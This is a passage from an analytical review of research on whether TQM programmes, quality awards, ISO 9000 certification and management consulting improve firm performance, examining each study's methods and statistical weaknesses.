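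The early winners' ROA held steady for two years after the award while the controls' fell by a point, so the winners gained about one point relative to them. The full model gives a similar gain of 0.97 points. The late winners' lead shrank and then disappeared, although their differences from the controls were never significant.

Corredor and Goñi conclude that pioneers benefit and latecomers do not, but the evidence that pioneers benefit is thin. In the year after the award, five of the seven measures improved for early winners at the 10 per cent level, but only cash flow was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 21 tests on the early winners, one result at that level would be expected by chance. Five results at the 10 per cent level are more than chance would usually produce, but several of them are measures of profit that tend to move together. One of the five may also involve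 a copying error, since the estimates for value added per employee are almost identical in the tables for early and late winners, down to the diagnostic statistics.

The finding that TQM has no general effect is also uncertain. The award term equals one in a single year and zero in all others, including later years when a lasting benefit should still be present. A permanent improvement would therefore also raise performance in the comparison years, and the model would understate it.

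Award winners were slightly ahead of their controls before they won. Three years before the award, the winners as a group and their controls had nearly the same ROA (4.65 against 4.53 per cent). A year before it, the winners led by 1.4 points, but they had no significant lead on the other six measures. Corredor and Goñi cite Hendricks and Singhal's estimate that a programme takes about two and a half years to set up and produce its first benefits, so an ROA lead that appears two years before the prize could as easily be an early result of TQM as a sign that better firms choose it.

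The date of a prize is also a rough guide to when a firm adopted TQM. A firm that started in 1994 but did not win until 2002 would count as a late adopter.

### Which practices go with good results

Researchers use questionnaires to score each TQM practice separately, because company accounts can't show which practice is responsible for a gain. Powell (1995), in *Total quality management as competitive advantage*, surveyed 54 firms with more than 50 employees and scored them on twelve practices, including committed leadership, closeness to customers and suppliers, benchmarking (comparing a firm's work with that of leading firms), training, employee empowerment, process improvement and measurement. Managers rated their firm's financial performance, profitability and revenue growth over three years, partly in comparison with competitors.

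Executive commitment, an open culture and employee empowerment were associated with better performance, while quality training, process improvement and benchmarking generally were not. Powell concluded that firms with the right culture can outperform competitors whether or not they call what they do TQM.

He explains this result by arguing that competitors can copy a technique much more easily than they can copy trust between managers and workers. A technique that every competitor has adopted can work well and still give none of them an advantage, so his result is weaker evidence against process improvement than it may seem.

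The small sample could also have hidden real effects. With 54 firms, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A practice with a modest but worthwhile effect could easily have a smaller correlation than that.

Larger surveys had similar results. Samson and Terziovski (1999), in *The relationship between total quality management practices and operational performance*, used questionnaires from about 1,200 manufacturers in Australia and New Zealand. They grouped the practices much as the Baldrige criteria do and related them to operating performance. Leadership, the management of people, and customer focus were the strongest predictors. A sample of that size can detect a correlation as small as 0.06, so the weaker results for the other categories are much less likely to be due to a lack of data.

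Dow, Samson and Ford (1999), in *Exploding the myth*, examined which practices were associated with better product quality, an outcome closer than profit to what Deming promised. Among nearly 700 Australian manufacturing sites, employee commitment, a shared vision and customer focus were associated with better quality, while benchmarking, work teams, advanced manufacturing technology and close relations with suppliers were not.

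Terziovski and Samson (1999), in *The link between total quality management practice and organisational performance*, were more cautious about TQM as a whole. In a large random sample of Australian and New Zealand manufacturers, they found "mixed results" after allowing for company size and industry. The relationship between TQM and performance differed between industries and between large and small firms, particularly for defect rates, warranty costs and new products. It did not depend on whether a firm held an ISO 9000 certificate. They still thought a typical manufacturer was more likely to do well with TQM than without it. Samson was an author of all three papers, which cover the same region and period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected studies would be.

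*Total quality management implementation and competitive advantage* (Douglas and Judge, 2001) measured how fully 229 hospitals had put TQM into practice, from the involvement of senior managers to the use of quality methods. Hospitals that had implemented it more fully reported better growth, profitability and market share. The relationship was stronger in hospitals that combined TQM with tight structural control, and in those that put more effort into exploring new ways of working. This suggests that the same programme helps some organisations more than others, though it doesn't settle whether culture matters more than technique.

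Powell and the Australian researchers used different samples and measures, but they agree that leadership and the treatment of employees predict performance better than specific tools do. Two of the Australian surveys found the same for customer focus. This counts against borrowing one technique from TQM and leaving the rest. Managers can't use the finding to decide how much to inspect, because none of Powell's twelve measures covers the amount of inspection.

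### When one manager rates both the programme and the results

In a typical survey of this kind, the same person rates both the firm's TQM practices and its performance. A quality manager who is proud of the programme may give high marks to the firm's leadership and to its performance against competitors, while a worn-out manager at an equally good firm may give both low marks. Across hundreds of firms, these moods and loyalties create a correlation between the two sets of ratings even if TQM and performance are unrelated.

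A simple model shows how large it can get. Suppose that the true quality of a firm's programme and its true performance are unrelated, and that each manager adds the same personal dose of optimism to both ratings:

rated programme = true programme + optimism

rated performance = true performance + optimism

If the two true quantities vary equally between firms, and optimism varies *v* times as much (measured as variance), the correlation between the ratings is:

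correlation = *v* ÷ (1 + *v*)

If *v* is 0.25, the correlation is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. In a survey of 1,200 firms, this would be highly statistically significant, even though TQM has no effect in this example. Surveying more firms would make the false result look more certain.

The bias may also explain part of the finding about leadership and culture. A manager's mood has little influence on whether he reports that his firm does benchmarking, because that is a fact. Ratings of "open culture" or "committed leadership" depend more on impressions, and the same leaders who seem committed when the company is making money seem out of touch when it is losing money. Optimism therefore affects ratings of culture more than ratings of tools, so culture will predict performance better even if culture and tools have the same true effect.

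A firm's finances can also affect how it treats its employees. A profitable firm can afford to train its staff and give them more freedom, while a firm close to bankruptcy tends to centralise decisions. A questionnaire filled in on a single date can't show whether good treatment of employees produced the profits or resulted from them.

Douglas and Judge partly addressed this problem by obtaining experts' assessments of performance as well as the hospitals' own ratings. TQM was associated with better performance on both. The manager's mood doesn't affect an outside expert's rating, so this is stronger evidence than self-ratings alone, although a hospital's reputation may influence experts. Corredor and Goñi said they used prizes instead of a questionnaire partly because people inside a firm are subjective.

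### What pooling the studies adds

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to get a more precise estimate than any one of them can provide. Nair (2006), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between quality management practices and firm performance*, pooled published correlations and found that quality practices generally went with better performance, though the strength of the relationship varied with circumstances. *A meta-analysis of the effect of TQM on competitive advantage* (2007) pooled results for leadership commitment, teams, culture, training and process efficiency, and Corredor and Goñi list it among the studies that favour TQM. Prashar (2017), in *TQM as business strategy*, still described TQM's effect on the bottom line as "a much-debated topic" among academics and managers.

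The largest of these analyses, *Re-examining the quality management and firm performance relationships* (Prashar, 2024), covers 364 estimated effects from 135 independent samples in 31 countries, with 30,015 observations of firms. The relationship between TQM and performance varied in strength across five dimensions of TQM, some cultural and some technical, and three dimensions of performance. Prashar also found that TQM was more effective in countries whose cultures reward collective behaviour, distribute power more equally and prefer clear rules to ambiguity.

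Pooling surveys reduces chance error. Some surveys happen to draw unusually successful TQM firms and others unusually unsuccessful ones, and these differences tend to cancel out. Shared bias remains, because it pushes nearly every survey in the same direction. Suppose the true correlation is 0.1 and managers' optimism adds 0.2 in every study. The average of 135 studies will be close to 0.3. With 30,000 observations, the margin of error will be only about 0.01 on either side, far too narrow to include the true value.

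The result on national culture could also have two explanations. Teams and shared responsibility may work better where people already value the group. But people in some countries are also more willing to choose the top of the scale on a questionnaire. If optimism affects answers more in some countries, the correlation between TQM and performance will be higher there even if the programmes work no better.

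A meta-analysis could test for this bias by comparing studies that used company accounts or outside assessors with those in which one person supplied every answer. If the correlation were much smaller in the first group, most of the pooled correlation would come from relying on one person's answers rather than from a real link between TQM and performance.

### Does TQM affect profit directly?

Wayhan and colleagues (2013) suggest in *TQM and financial performance* that findings of a direct effect of TQM on financial results may be artefacts of the methods used. Deming's argument gives this view some support, because it puts several steps between a better process and a higher profit. A study that finds a strong direct effect may be measuring something else, such as the optimism of its respondents or the lead that good firms already had.

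Surveys that measured the intermediate steps found that TQM affected financial results indirectly. Kaynak (2003), in *The relationship between total quality management practices and their effects on firm performance*, surveyed 214 firms and found that TQM practices affected operating performance, which then affected financial results. Sila (2007), in *Examining the effects of contextual factors on TQM and performance*, used data on 286 firms and found that TQM directly affected customer results, employee results and the organisation's effectiveness. It could improve financial and market results only through those three.

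An indirect effect still raises profit, so the distinction matters mainly for predicting when TQM will not raise profit. If profits rise only when customers notice the improvement, a firm whose customers buy entirely on price could improve its processes and earn nothing extra from sales. Kaynak's and Sila's results also come from questionnaires, so the bias may affect their intermediate steps.

The studies based on accounts have mixed results. Corredor and Goñi found no general effect after removing each firm's permanent advantages, which fits what Wayhan and colleagues suspected. Easton and Jarrell found a gain using accounts and share prices. Optimistic survey respondents can't explain that gain, but the selection of firms might.

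### Returns of 207 to 1 and 820 to 1

The most striking figures in this literature, which concern the Baldrige programme itself, also come from managers' answers. In the 2001 evaluation that NIST commissioned, Link and Scott estimated that the programme's benefits were worth 207 times its cost. They asked organisations how much they would have had to spend to reach the same level of expertise in quality management if the Baldrige Award had never existed, so their estimate does not measure whether TQM made firms more profitable.

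The programme's own office ran the survey, which went to 875 organisations that belonged to the American Society for Quality. Of these, 65 replied and 23 had assessed themselves against the Baldrige criteria or similar ones. Only 14 answered the question about spending. After subtracting what the assessments had cost them, Link and Scott put the average net benefit at $17.7 million each. They then projected this to the rest of the society's member organisations and, on the assumption that everyone else benefited equally, to the whole economy:

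| Who receives the benefit | Estimated net benefit | Ratio to programme cost ($119 million) |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 organisations that answered | about $248 million | about 2 to 1 |
| All 875 member organisations | $2.17 billion | 18.2 to 1 |
| The whole US economy | $24.65 billion | 207 to 1 |

The first row is the average multiplied by 14. The answers themselves therefore support a ratio of about two, and the rest comes from extrapolation.

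Link and Scott made the first projection with an equation that predicts an organisation's benefit from its size, using four coefficients and 14 data points. For an organisation with annual sales of $10 million, outside transport, communications and utilities, it predicts a benefit of about $94 million, more than nine times its sales. They called the final estimate conservative because they used the lower end of a statistical range and allowed for the fact that many members had never done an assessment. Those adjustments allow for random error, but not for a flaw in the equation itself or for the possibility that managers could not really answer the question. A firm might never have wanted that level of expertise if it had had to pay for it.

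Ten years later, Link and Scott (2011) surveyed the 273 organisations that had applied for the Baldrige award between 2007 and 2010, and 45 responded. In *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*, they scaled the answers up to all the applicants and estimated that the avoided spending alone was 3 times the cost.

The ratio rose to 820 because they added two further benefits. They asked each organisation to imagine that it had pursued quality without the Baldrige criteria, and to estimate how much less its customers would have valued its products, beyond the price they paid, and how much lower its earnings would have been, both as a percentage of sales. The lowest answer printed on the form, other than zero, was 5 to 10 per cent, though organisations could write in another figure. The customers' benefit raised the ratio from 3 to 107, and the extra earnings raised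 it to 820. More than 99 per cent of the estimated benefit therefore comes from answers to hypothetical questions, given by organisations that had chosen to apply for the award.

The 2011 study counted all the programme's costs but none of the benefits to the many organisations that use the criteria without applying. The programme is also cheap, so it could easily be worth its budget. But even the 3-to-1 ratio depends on what applicants believed they would otherwise have spent.

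NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts*, which has data up to 2024, still gives the ratio of the programme's benefits "for the U.S. economy" to its costs as 820 to 1.

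## Firms certified to ISO 9000

Researchers can identify certified firms from a register, so they do not have to ask managers how thoroughly they practise quality management or limit themselves to the few firms that win prizes. But a certificate shows only that a firm passed an audit.

### 554 American manufacturers

Corbett and colleagues started from a register of 21,482 certified sites in the United States. The register and the database of company accounts had no common identifier, so the researchers spent more than two years matching company names, often by hand. About a third of the sites belonged to listed companies. Of the 7,238 listed manufacturers, 1,103 had earned at least one certificate between 1990 and 1997. The final sample was the 554 with usable accounts and a suitable control under every method of choosing controls.

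The baseline is two years before certification because firms usually need 6 to 18 months to prepare for their first certificate. In the main analysis, each certified firm was compared with the most similar uncertified firm in the same industry. The control's return on assets (ROA) had to be within 10 per cent of the certified firm's, and its total assets had to be between half and twice the certified firm's. Three years after certification, the average difference-in-differences effect on ROA was 3.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the certified firms' initial ROA of 15.7 per cent.

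The researchers repeated the calculation with five other sets of controls. Some sets consisted of a single firm and others of all the firms that met the criteria. The table gives the results in percentage points of ROA. Its last column compares the two groups in the year before the baseline, when the certificate should not yet have had any effect.

| Controls (always from the same industry) | Average effect after three years | Median effect | Difference in the year before the baseline |
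|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with similar ROA and assets | 3.9 | 2.6 | +0.7 |
| All firms with similar ROA and assets | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| One firm with similar ROA | 9.0 | 3.8 | −0.9 |
| All firms with similar ROA | 7.0 | 5.0 | −1.3 |
| One firm with similar assets | 5.8 | 3.6 | +0.5 |
| All firms with similar assets | 2.3 | 1.2 | +0.9 |

All six effects are statistically significant, but the largest average is almost four times the smallest.

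The last column helps to explain why. When the researchers matched on ROA alone, the controls had been gaining on the certified firms just before the baseline. Certified firms were unusually profitable, so an uncertified firm with the same ROA will sometimes be a mediocre firm in a very good year. When its ROA falls back, the certified firm appears to have gained even if nothing about it has changed. When the researchers matched on assets alone, the certified firms were already gaining on their controls before they began to prepare, so some of the later effect may continue an existing trend. The large group of controls with similar ROA and similar assets has neither problem, and it gives an average gain of 4.1 points and a median of 3.0. The headline figure is therefore a reasonable summary of the averages, though the typical firm gained less.

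The three-year figure also covers only 147 of the 554 firms in the sample, down from 363 one year after certification and 233 after two. The accounts end in 1997, so only firms certified by 1994 could have three further years of data. In the year of certification, the average effect for all 554 firms was 2.1 points. Over the next three years, the average yearly changes were −0.3, +0.4 and −0.5 points, so the advantage of certified firms did not keep growing. The cumulative figure rises from 2.1 to 3.9 mainly because the later average covers only early certifiers, who had gained more. Perhaps early adopters benefit most, as Corredor and Goñi concluded about Spanish prize winners. Firms that did badly may also have disappeared from the accounts.

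Lower costs explain most of the gain. Certified firms' cost of goods sold started at 63 cents per dollar of sales, and by the third year it had fallen by 3.3 cents more than their controls' had. Their sales also grew faster for a time, but so did their assets, and sales per dollar of assets did not improve in the long run. Award winners, by contrast, stood out for growth and gained little in margin. Certified firms are thus better evidence than award winners for Deming's claim that good processes reduce costs, although the cost ratio also falls if a certificate allows a firm to charge more. The standard requires checks, so these results are not evidence for inspecting less.

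Corbett and colleagues did not think the certificate alone had produced such a large effect. Something changed at these firms in the two years before certification, possibly including other good management decisions. They suggest that preparing for the audit gives a capable firm an occasion to improve, while a badly run firm may gain little from it. They also tried to model the decision to certify to correct for selection, but they abandoned the model because it predicted very poorly which firms would certify and its results varied greatly with the details. They also decided against matching firms on propensity scores, which estimate each firm's likelihood of certifying.

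### Survival, jobs and pay in California

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied single-plant firms in California to avoid the problem of companies with many sites. They compared firms that adopted ISO 9001 with matched firms that did not, nearly 1,000 in all.

The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the firms that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings per employee. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The results do not support the fear that documented procedures make jobs worse, at least as measured by pay and injuries. But average earnings can rise because a firm hires more skilled people, so existing employees did not necessarily get a raise.

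The survival result is the most vulnerable to selection bias. An owner who expects to close within two years has no reason to spend months preparing for an audit. A firm about to lose its main customer may look the same as its match in size and industry, even though its owner knows about the coming loss. Some of the difference in survival may therefore reflect what owners already expected.

If certification does keep weak firms alive, though, the growth figures understate its benefits. The weak firms it keeps open lower the average growth of surviving adopters, while similar firms without certification have closed and are left out of the non-adopters' average.

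Levine and Toffel did not include profit among their main outcomes. If certificates give firms access to new customers, sales and jobs should grow faster whether or not certification improves the work inside the plant.

### Profitable firms that did not become more profitable

*ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability* (Heras, Dick and Casadesús, 2002), which Corbett and colleagues cited as evidence of selection, reached the opposite conclusion from theirs about profit. The researchers took random samples of 400 certified and 400 uncertified firms in the Basque Country, a region with about 6 per cent of Spain's economic output but close to 20 per cent of its certificates. They followed sales and ROA from 1994 to 1998 and compared each certified firm's results before and after its first certificate. The certified firms did better, but they had done so before certification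 too. The researchers found no evidence that these firms improved afterwards, and concluded that successful firms are more likely to seek a certificate.

They also describe a Danish study by Häversjö, who used the accounts of 800 companies from 1989 to 1995. Certified firms' return on capital averaged 24.3 per cent before certification and 23.6 per cent in the three years after it, but their sales grew faster than those of uncertified firms for four years. Martínez-Costa and Martínez-Lorente (2007), in *A triple analysis of ISO 9000 effects on company performance*, also used objective measures of performance and concluded that certification can reduce profitability. They blame the pressure to certify in markets where a certificate is almost compulsory. A firm that certifies only to comply pays for the system without gaining an advantage over competitors that have done the same.

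The Basque and American results may be less contradictory than they look. Corbett and colleagues noticed that in many cases the ROA of certified firms had hardly risen, while that of their controls had fallen substantially. Suppose a certified firm has an ROA of 16 per cent before and after certification, an uncertified firm that starts at the same level falls to 12, and the average uncertified firm stays at 10. A researcher who compares the certified firm with the average will find a six-point lead both before and after, and so no effect, while one who compares it with the firm that started at the same level will find a four-point effect.

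The right comparison depends on why the certified firm was so profitable to begin with. If its profits would normally have drifted back towards the average, the certificate may have helped the firm keep them. If they came from lasting strengths that the control lacked, the firm would have kept them anyway. Corbett and colleagues checked the year before the baseline, which makes it less likely that the controls were just having a lucky year, but a single year is a short time for telling lasting strengths from luck. Their sample was larger than the Basque one, and they could follow some firms for longer.

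A null average may also hide differences between firms. In the surveys that Heras and colleagues reviewed, results depended heavily on the motive for certifying. Six of eight surveys found lower costs or less waste where firms had strong reasons of their own, such as a wish to improve their processes, compared with three of eight where such motives were weak or absent. However, managers reported these results themselves, and those who championed the certificate as a way to improve the firm have a reason to say that it worked.

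### The British study of 2026

The largest study so far, Li, Moffat and Kneller's *The economic value of accredited management systems certification* (March 2026), linked a register of British certificates to company accounts. It covers 34,583 firms certified to ISO 9001 and 14,060 certified to ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, with 12,647 firms holding both. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) commissioned and published the research. It has an interest in the result because it approves the bodies that issue the certificates.

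On average, certified firms had 48 per cent more revenue than uncertified ones, 31 per cent more employees and 17 per cent higher labour productivity, measured as revenue per employee. Most of the difference in size disappeared once Li and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age and legal form, as older firms and limited companies tend to be larger. After this adjustment, the gap was about 12 per cent for revenue and about 8 per cent for productivity. The employment gap was about 3 per cent and no longer statistically significant.

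Li and colleagues estimated the effect of certification itself by applying difference-in-differences to accounts from 2015 onwards. They compared firms that first certified in that period with firms that never did and, like Corredor and Goñi, allowed for firm and year effects. Their method also avoids a known error in older versions of the technique, which sometimes use already certified firms as controls for firms that certify later.

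They estimated the effects on the logarithm of revenue and of productivity, on which a change of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 1 per cent. The estimate for revenue was −0.036, with a standard error of 0.037. For productivity it was 0.006, with a standard error of 0.036. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

revenue: −0.036 ± 1.96 × 0.037 = −0.109 to +0.037

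productivity: 0.006 ± 1.96 × 0.036 = −0.065 to +0.077

The next table gives these results as percentages. It also includes a second version, in which the researchers matched each certified firm with uncertified firms of the same size, age, industry, region and legal form.

| Outcome and method | Estimated effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all controls | −3.5% | −10.3% to +3.7% |
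| Revenue, matched controls | −1.8% | −10.4% to +7.7% |
| Productivity, all controls | +0.6% | −6.3% to +8.0% |
| Productivity, matched controls | +0.9% | −8.9% to +11.7% |

The revenue intervals exclude even the adjusted gap of 12 per cent, so that gap can't be mainly a short-run effect of certification on recent adopters. But they include both a gain and a loss of 3 per cent, which would be £390,000 of sales a year for a firm with the sample's median revenue of £13 million. For productivity, the matched interval is so wide that certification could account for all of the adjusted gap of 8 per cent or none of it.

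Li and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound for recent adopters, but the intervals are too wide to support that. They do have some good reasons to think the method misses part of the benefit. Firms prepare for 12 to 24 months, so some gains may arrive before the certificate does, and the method would count them as part of the firm's earlier performance. Still, an estimate this imprecise could as easily be too high as too low.

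The study also could not have detected the kind of gain Corbett and colleagues found. If a firm cuts its material costs by 3 per cent of sales and changes nothing else, its profit rises, but its revenue and revenue per employee stay the same. The British result therefore does not contradict the American one, because it covers different outcomes and its "certified" group combines ISO 9001 with ISO 14001.

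The two studies also cover different generations of adopters. By 2015, British customers had been asking for ISO 9001 for decades. Li and colleagues cite Benner and Veloso's study of car-industry suppliers, which found that early adopters gained financially but those that certified after most of the industry did not. In *Has ISO 9000 lost some of its lustre?*, Casadesús and Karapetrovic (2005) surveyed firms twice, four years apart. They concluded that the standards provide only limited benefits over time, although the cost of adopting and maintaining them had fallen substantially.

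Simple comparisons in the same British data suggest a much larger benefit. Median revenue among adopters was £9.5 million before certification and £14.1 million after it, while median employment fell from 38 to 25. Li and colleagues think this may reflect more efficient operations. Taken literally, the medians imply that revenue per employee more than doubled, from about £250,000 to £566,000, whereas the controlled estimate is an increase of 0.6 per cent. The gap probably arises partly because the revenue and employment medians describe different sets of firms. In 2022, 27,678 certified firms reported their employment, but only 8,459 reported their revenue.

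### The gain in construction

Li and colleagues found a clear gain in productivity only in construction. The estimate was 0.158, or about 17 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 35 per cent. With matched controls it rose to 29 per cent. A construction project depends on many trades doing their work in order and to standard, so better procedures could plausibly make a large difference.

The firms that later certified, however, already had a different productivity trend from other construction firms. The difference was significant at the 10 per cent level, and Li and colleagues accept that these firms may already have been improving faster. This is a serious weakness, because difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without certification.

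The researchers also tested seven industry groups on two outcomes each. Three of the 14 results were significant at the 10 per cent level, where one or two would be expected by chance. Besides the gain in construction, they found a fall in revenue in wholesale and retail and a fall in productivity of about 15 per cent in administrative and support services. All three industries failed the test for parallel trends, construction less clearly than the other two, so a reader who discounts the losses for that reason should also be cautious about the gain.

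Construction firms' revenue rose by an estimated 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant, so most of the estimated increase in revenue per employee would have to come from having fewer employees. A contractor that wins larger projects and subcontracts more of the work would show the same pattern without any improvement on site.

In the summary accompanying their full report, Li and colleagues mention the earlier difference in trends, but one heading is "ISO 9001 boosts productivity in construction". The analysis behind that heading did not separate ISO 9001 from ISO 14001.

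### The claim that certified firms are more resilient

UKAS's announcement emphasized a different finding, that certified firms coped better with Brexit, the COVID-19 pandemic and the rise in energy prices. Li and colleagues compared firms certified by 2013 with firms that never certified, year by year, after removing permanent differences between firms. They found no significant gap in 2015 or 2016. From 2017, the certified firms had higher revenue than their earlier position would predict, and to some extent higher productivity. The revenue gap narrowed in 2020 and was not significant in 2021, but it reopened in 2022 and lasted until the data ended in 2024. Firms with 100 or fewer employees accounted for most of the revenue gap.

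This design is weaker than the one for first-time adopters, because the researchers never observed these firms before certification. They can show that a group of long-certified firms did better after 2016, but not that certification was the reason. When they compared firms only with others of the same region, industry, age and legal form in each year, the gaps shrank and fewer were significant, though all remained positive.

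The timing also fits poorly with resilience. If certificates protect firms in a crisis, the advantage should be greatest when the crisis is worst, yet it faded during the pandemic. Li and colleagues suggest that the shock was severe enough to overwhelm the usual differences between firms. But they treat every year from 2017 on as a crisis year, so they have no later calm period for comparison. The pattern would look much the same if certified firms simply grew a little faster than others in most years.

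The register may exaggerate the advantage of certified firms. UKAS's data come mainly from current certificates, and only 1,487 ISO 9001 certificates, about 4 per cent, had expired by the end of 2022. The researchers also could not link some certified organisations to accounts because those organisations had gone out of business. A firm that was certified in 2013 and failed in 2018 is therefore likely to be missing. If the uncertified group includes firms whose sales collapsed before they closed, certified firms will look more resilient partly because the data leave out certified firms that failed.

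Firms with only ISO 9001 had an advantage, while firms with only ISO 14001 had almost none. This counts in favour of ISO 9001 because both groups had chosen to be audited, so a general tendency of well-run firms to seek certificates would not explain the difference. But only about 1,400 firms in the whole dataset held ISO 14001 alone, and fewer still had done so by 2013, so a real advantage among them would have been hard to detect.

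### What the pooled results show

Manders's doctoral thesis, *Implementation and Impact of ISO 9001* (2014), includes two meta-analyses of earlier studies. She concludes that the standard leads to operational and market benefits in most cases. The size of the benefit varied with time since certification, version of the standard, country, industry and company size. An earlier version of her work on financial results, written with de Vries and Blind, is described by Li and colleagues. In that version, certification was generally associated with higher sales but did not reliably reduce costs or improve profit ratios in the short run.

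Häversjö also found higher sales without higher profit ratios in Denmark. Certificates may therefore help firms mainly by satisfying customers who ask for them. The main exception is Corbett and colleagues' finding on costs, which comes from one country in years when certificates were still new there. Pooling the studies cannot show which of these explanations is right, because many of them compare certified firms with uncertified ones, so their results include the lead that successful firms had before certification.

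Manders also studied work inside a certified company, which is rare in this field. She interviewed employees and found that some did not use ISO 9001 in their daily work. Those who did tended to know about the standard, think it useful and easy to use, and feel responsible for it. Employees of the same certified firm can therefore work quite differently, and studies of certificates and accounts cannot detect this.

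### Firms that gave up the certificate

If certification improves performance, firms that drop it might lose some of the gain. Li and colleagues identified 960 firms that had given up ISO 9001 by 2022. Their median revenue was £15.0 million while they held the certificate and £13.5 million afterwards. Median employment fell from 66 to 55, and the median value of buildings, machines and other tangible assets fell from £979,000 to £389,000. Li and colleagues say this may indicate that certification helps sustain a business.

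It is at least as likely that firms dropped their certificates because they were shrinking. A shrinking firm looks for costs to cut, and audit fees are easy to cut. A firm that loses its only customer that required a certificate will also shrink and stop renewing at about the same time. Li and colleagues did not compare these firms with similar ones that kept their certificates, and they warn against treating the figures as causal. By their own measure of productivity, dropping the certificate would even look beneficial, since median revenue divided by median employment rose from about £227,000 per employee to about £246,000.

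The data also don't reliably show how often firms give up certification. Li and colleagues infer from the small number of expired certificates that nearly all firms renew, but a register compiled mainly from current certificates will contain few expired ones, no matter how many firms have left. To learn what happens when certification ends, researchers would need old copies of the register so they could follow every firm certified in, say, 2010.

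### The effect on innovation

A system that makes work more consistent may also make it harder to try something new. Benner and Tushman tested this in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), using 20 years of patents and ISO 9000 certificates from the photography and paint industries. They distinguished inventions that build on knowledge a firm already uses from those that rely on knowledge new to the firm. As firms did more process management, inventions based on existing knowledge increased both in number and as a share of the total. They concluded that improving what a firm already does tends to crowd out exploration.

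Their explanation is that process improvement favours projects with quick and measurable results. An engineer who reduces variation in an existing film coating can show the gain within months, while one working on an electronic replacement for film will produce failures and inconsistent results for years and will look inefficient on the same measures. The photography industry was a good place to look for this problem because digital cameras were about to replace its main product.

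The patent data do not prove that certification made firms less inventive overall. The share of exploratory inventions can fall while their number stays the same if the firm produces more non-exploratory ones. Firms that expect their technology to remain stable may also be more interested in process management to begin with. Many process improvements are never patented, so patent data leave out some of the creative work that quality programmes encourage.

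Benner and Veloso's study of car-industry suppliers suggests that the benefit of ISO 9000 also depends on how well the standard fits the firm's technology. Li and colleagues report that, in this study, firms with a very narrow or very broad range of technologies gained less from ISO 9000 than those in between. Studies of profit over three or five years would also miss most of the harm from neglecting exploration, since a firm can earn good returns from an improved product for a long time before a new technology replaces it.

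## Randomised trials of quality and management practices

Award winners, TQM adopters and certified firms all chose their programmes, and matching can't fully remove the selection effect. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which firms get help with the programme. Firms with ambitious managers, loyal customers or new machines are then equally likely to land in either group, so the selection effect is zero on average. In any single trial, several of the best firms may still land in one group by chance, but statisticians can work out how large a gap chance alone is likely to produce, which they can't do for a selection effect of unknown size.

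### The Indian weaving plants

*Does Management Matter* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial with large firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. The researchers offered 66 firms free advice from an international consultancy, and 17 agreed to take part. These firms were family-owned and averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales. They had 28 plants in total, of which the researchers could follow 20 closely. The researchers randomly assigned 14 of these 20 plants to the full programme and six to a control group. No firm had plants in both groups, so in effect the trial compared 11 treated firms with six control firms.

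The consultants spent a month in every plant, including the controls. They reviewed how managers ran the plant, set up regular measurement of output, stocks and quality, and recommended changes. In the treatment plants, they then stayed for another four months to help managers introduce as many of 38 standard practices as possible. Treatment plants received an average of 733 hours of consulting, compared with 225 for control plants.

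Eight of the 38 practices concerned quality control. Before the trial, nearly all the plants recorded defects, but none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them. The workers who checked and mended the cloth had neither the means nor the incentive to get the cause of a defect fixed, so a faulty loom could spoil cloth for weeks. Under the new system, managers met every day to discuss the latest defects and could deal with a faulty loom the day after it showed up in the figures. Over time, the records also showed which designs, yarns, looms and weavers produced the most defects.

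The next table gives the share of plants that used the main quality practices before the trial and at the end of the four months.

| Practice | Treatment, before | Treatment, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record defects | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Record defects by type | 29% | 93% | 17% | 100% |
| Monitor defects daily | 29% | 100% | 17% | 50% |
| Analyse defects and plan action | 0% | 71% | 0% | 17% |
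| Hold daily meetings on defects and grading | 7% | 86% | 17% | 33% |

After their single month of advice, all six control plants were recording defects by type, so the two groups' quality practices differed mainly in what managers did with the records. But the treatment plants also changed their maintenance, stock control and pay, so we can't attribute all of their later improvement to the daily quality meetings.

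### Fewer defects, and weaker evidence on stocks and output

Bloom and colleagues measured quality with an index that gives more weight to severe defects. The table shows their estimates of the programme's effect, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect | 95 per cent confidence interval | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects index | −32% | −51% to −7% | 0.02 |
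| Stock of yarn | −16% | −30% to −0.5% | 0.14 |
| Output | +6% | −1% to +13% | 0.10 |

The usual statistical formulas can be unreliable with only 17 firms, so the researchers added a permutation test, which relies directly on the random assignment. They recalculated the effect as if a different set of 11 firms had received the programme, and repeated this for 1,000 of the 12,376 possible sets. Only about 2 per cent of these sets produced a change in defects as large as the real one, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For yarn and output the figures were 14 and 10 per cent, so luck is harder to rule out.

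The final analysis, published in 2013, found larger gains. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last*, give them as a 9.4 per cent rise in output and a 16.6 per cent rise in productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined. They estimate that profits rose by about $325,000 a year per plant. The researchers calculated the profit figure from the physical improvements because the firms would not show them their accounts.

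The tendency of people to work better when watched is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the consultants also visited the control plants, whose managers did not know they were controls. A bigger concern is that the consultants measured the results of their own advice. Bloom and colleagues tried to guard against bias by visiting the firms about every other month to review the figures with the directors and look at the factory floor.

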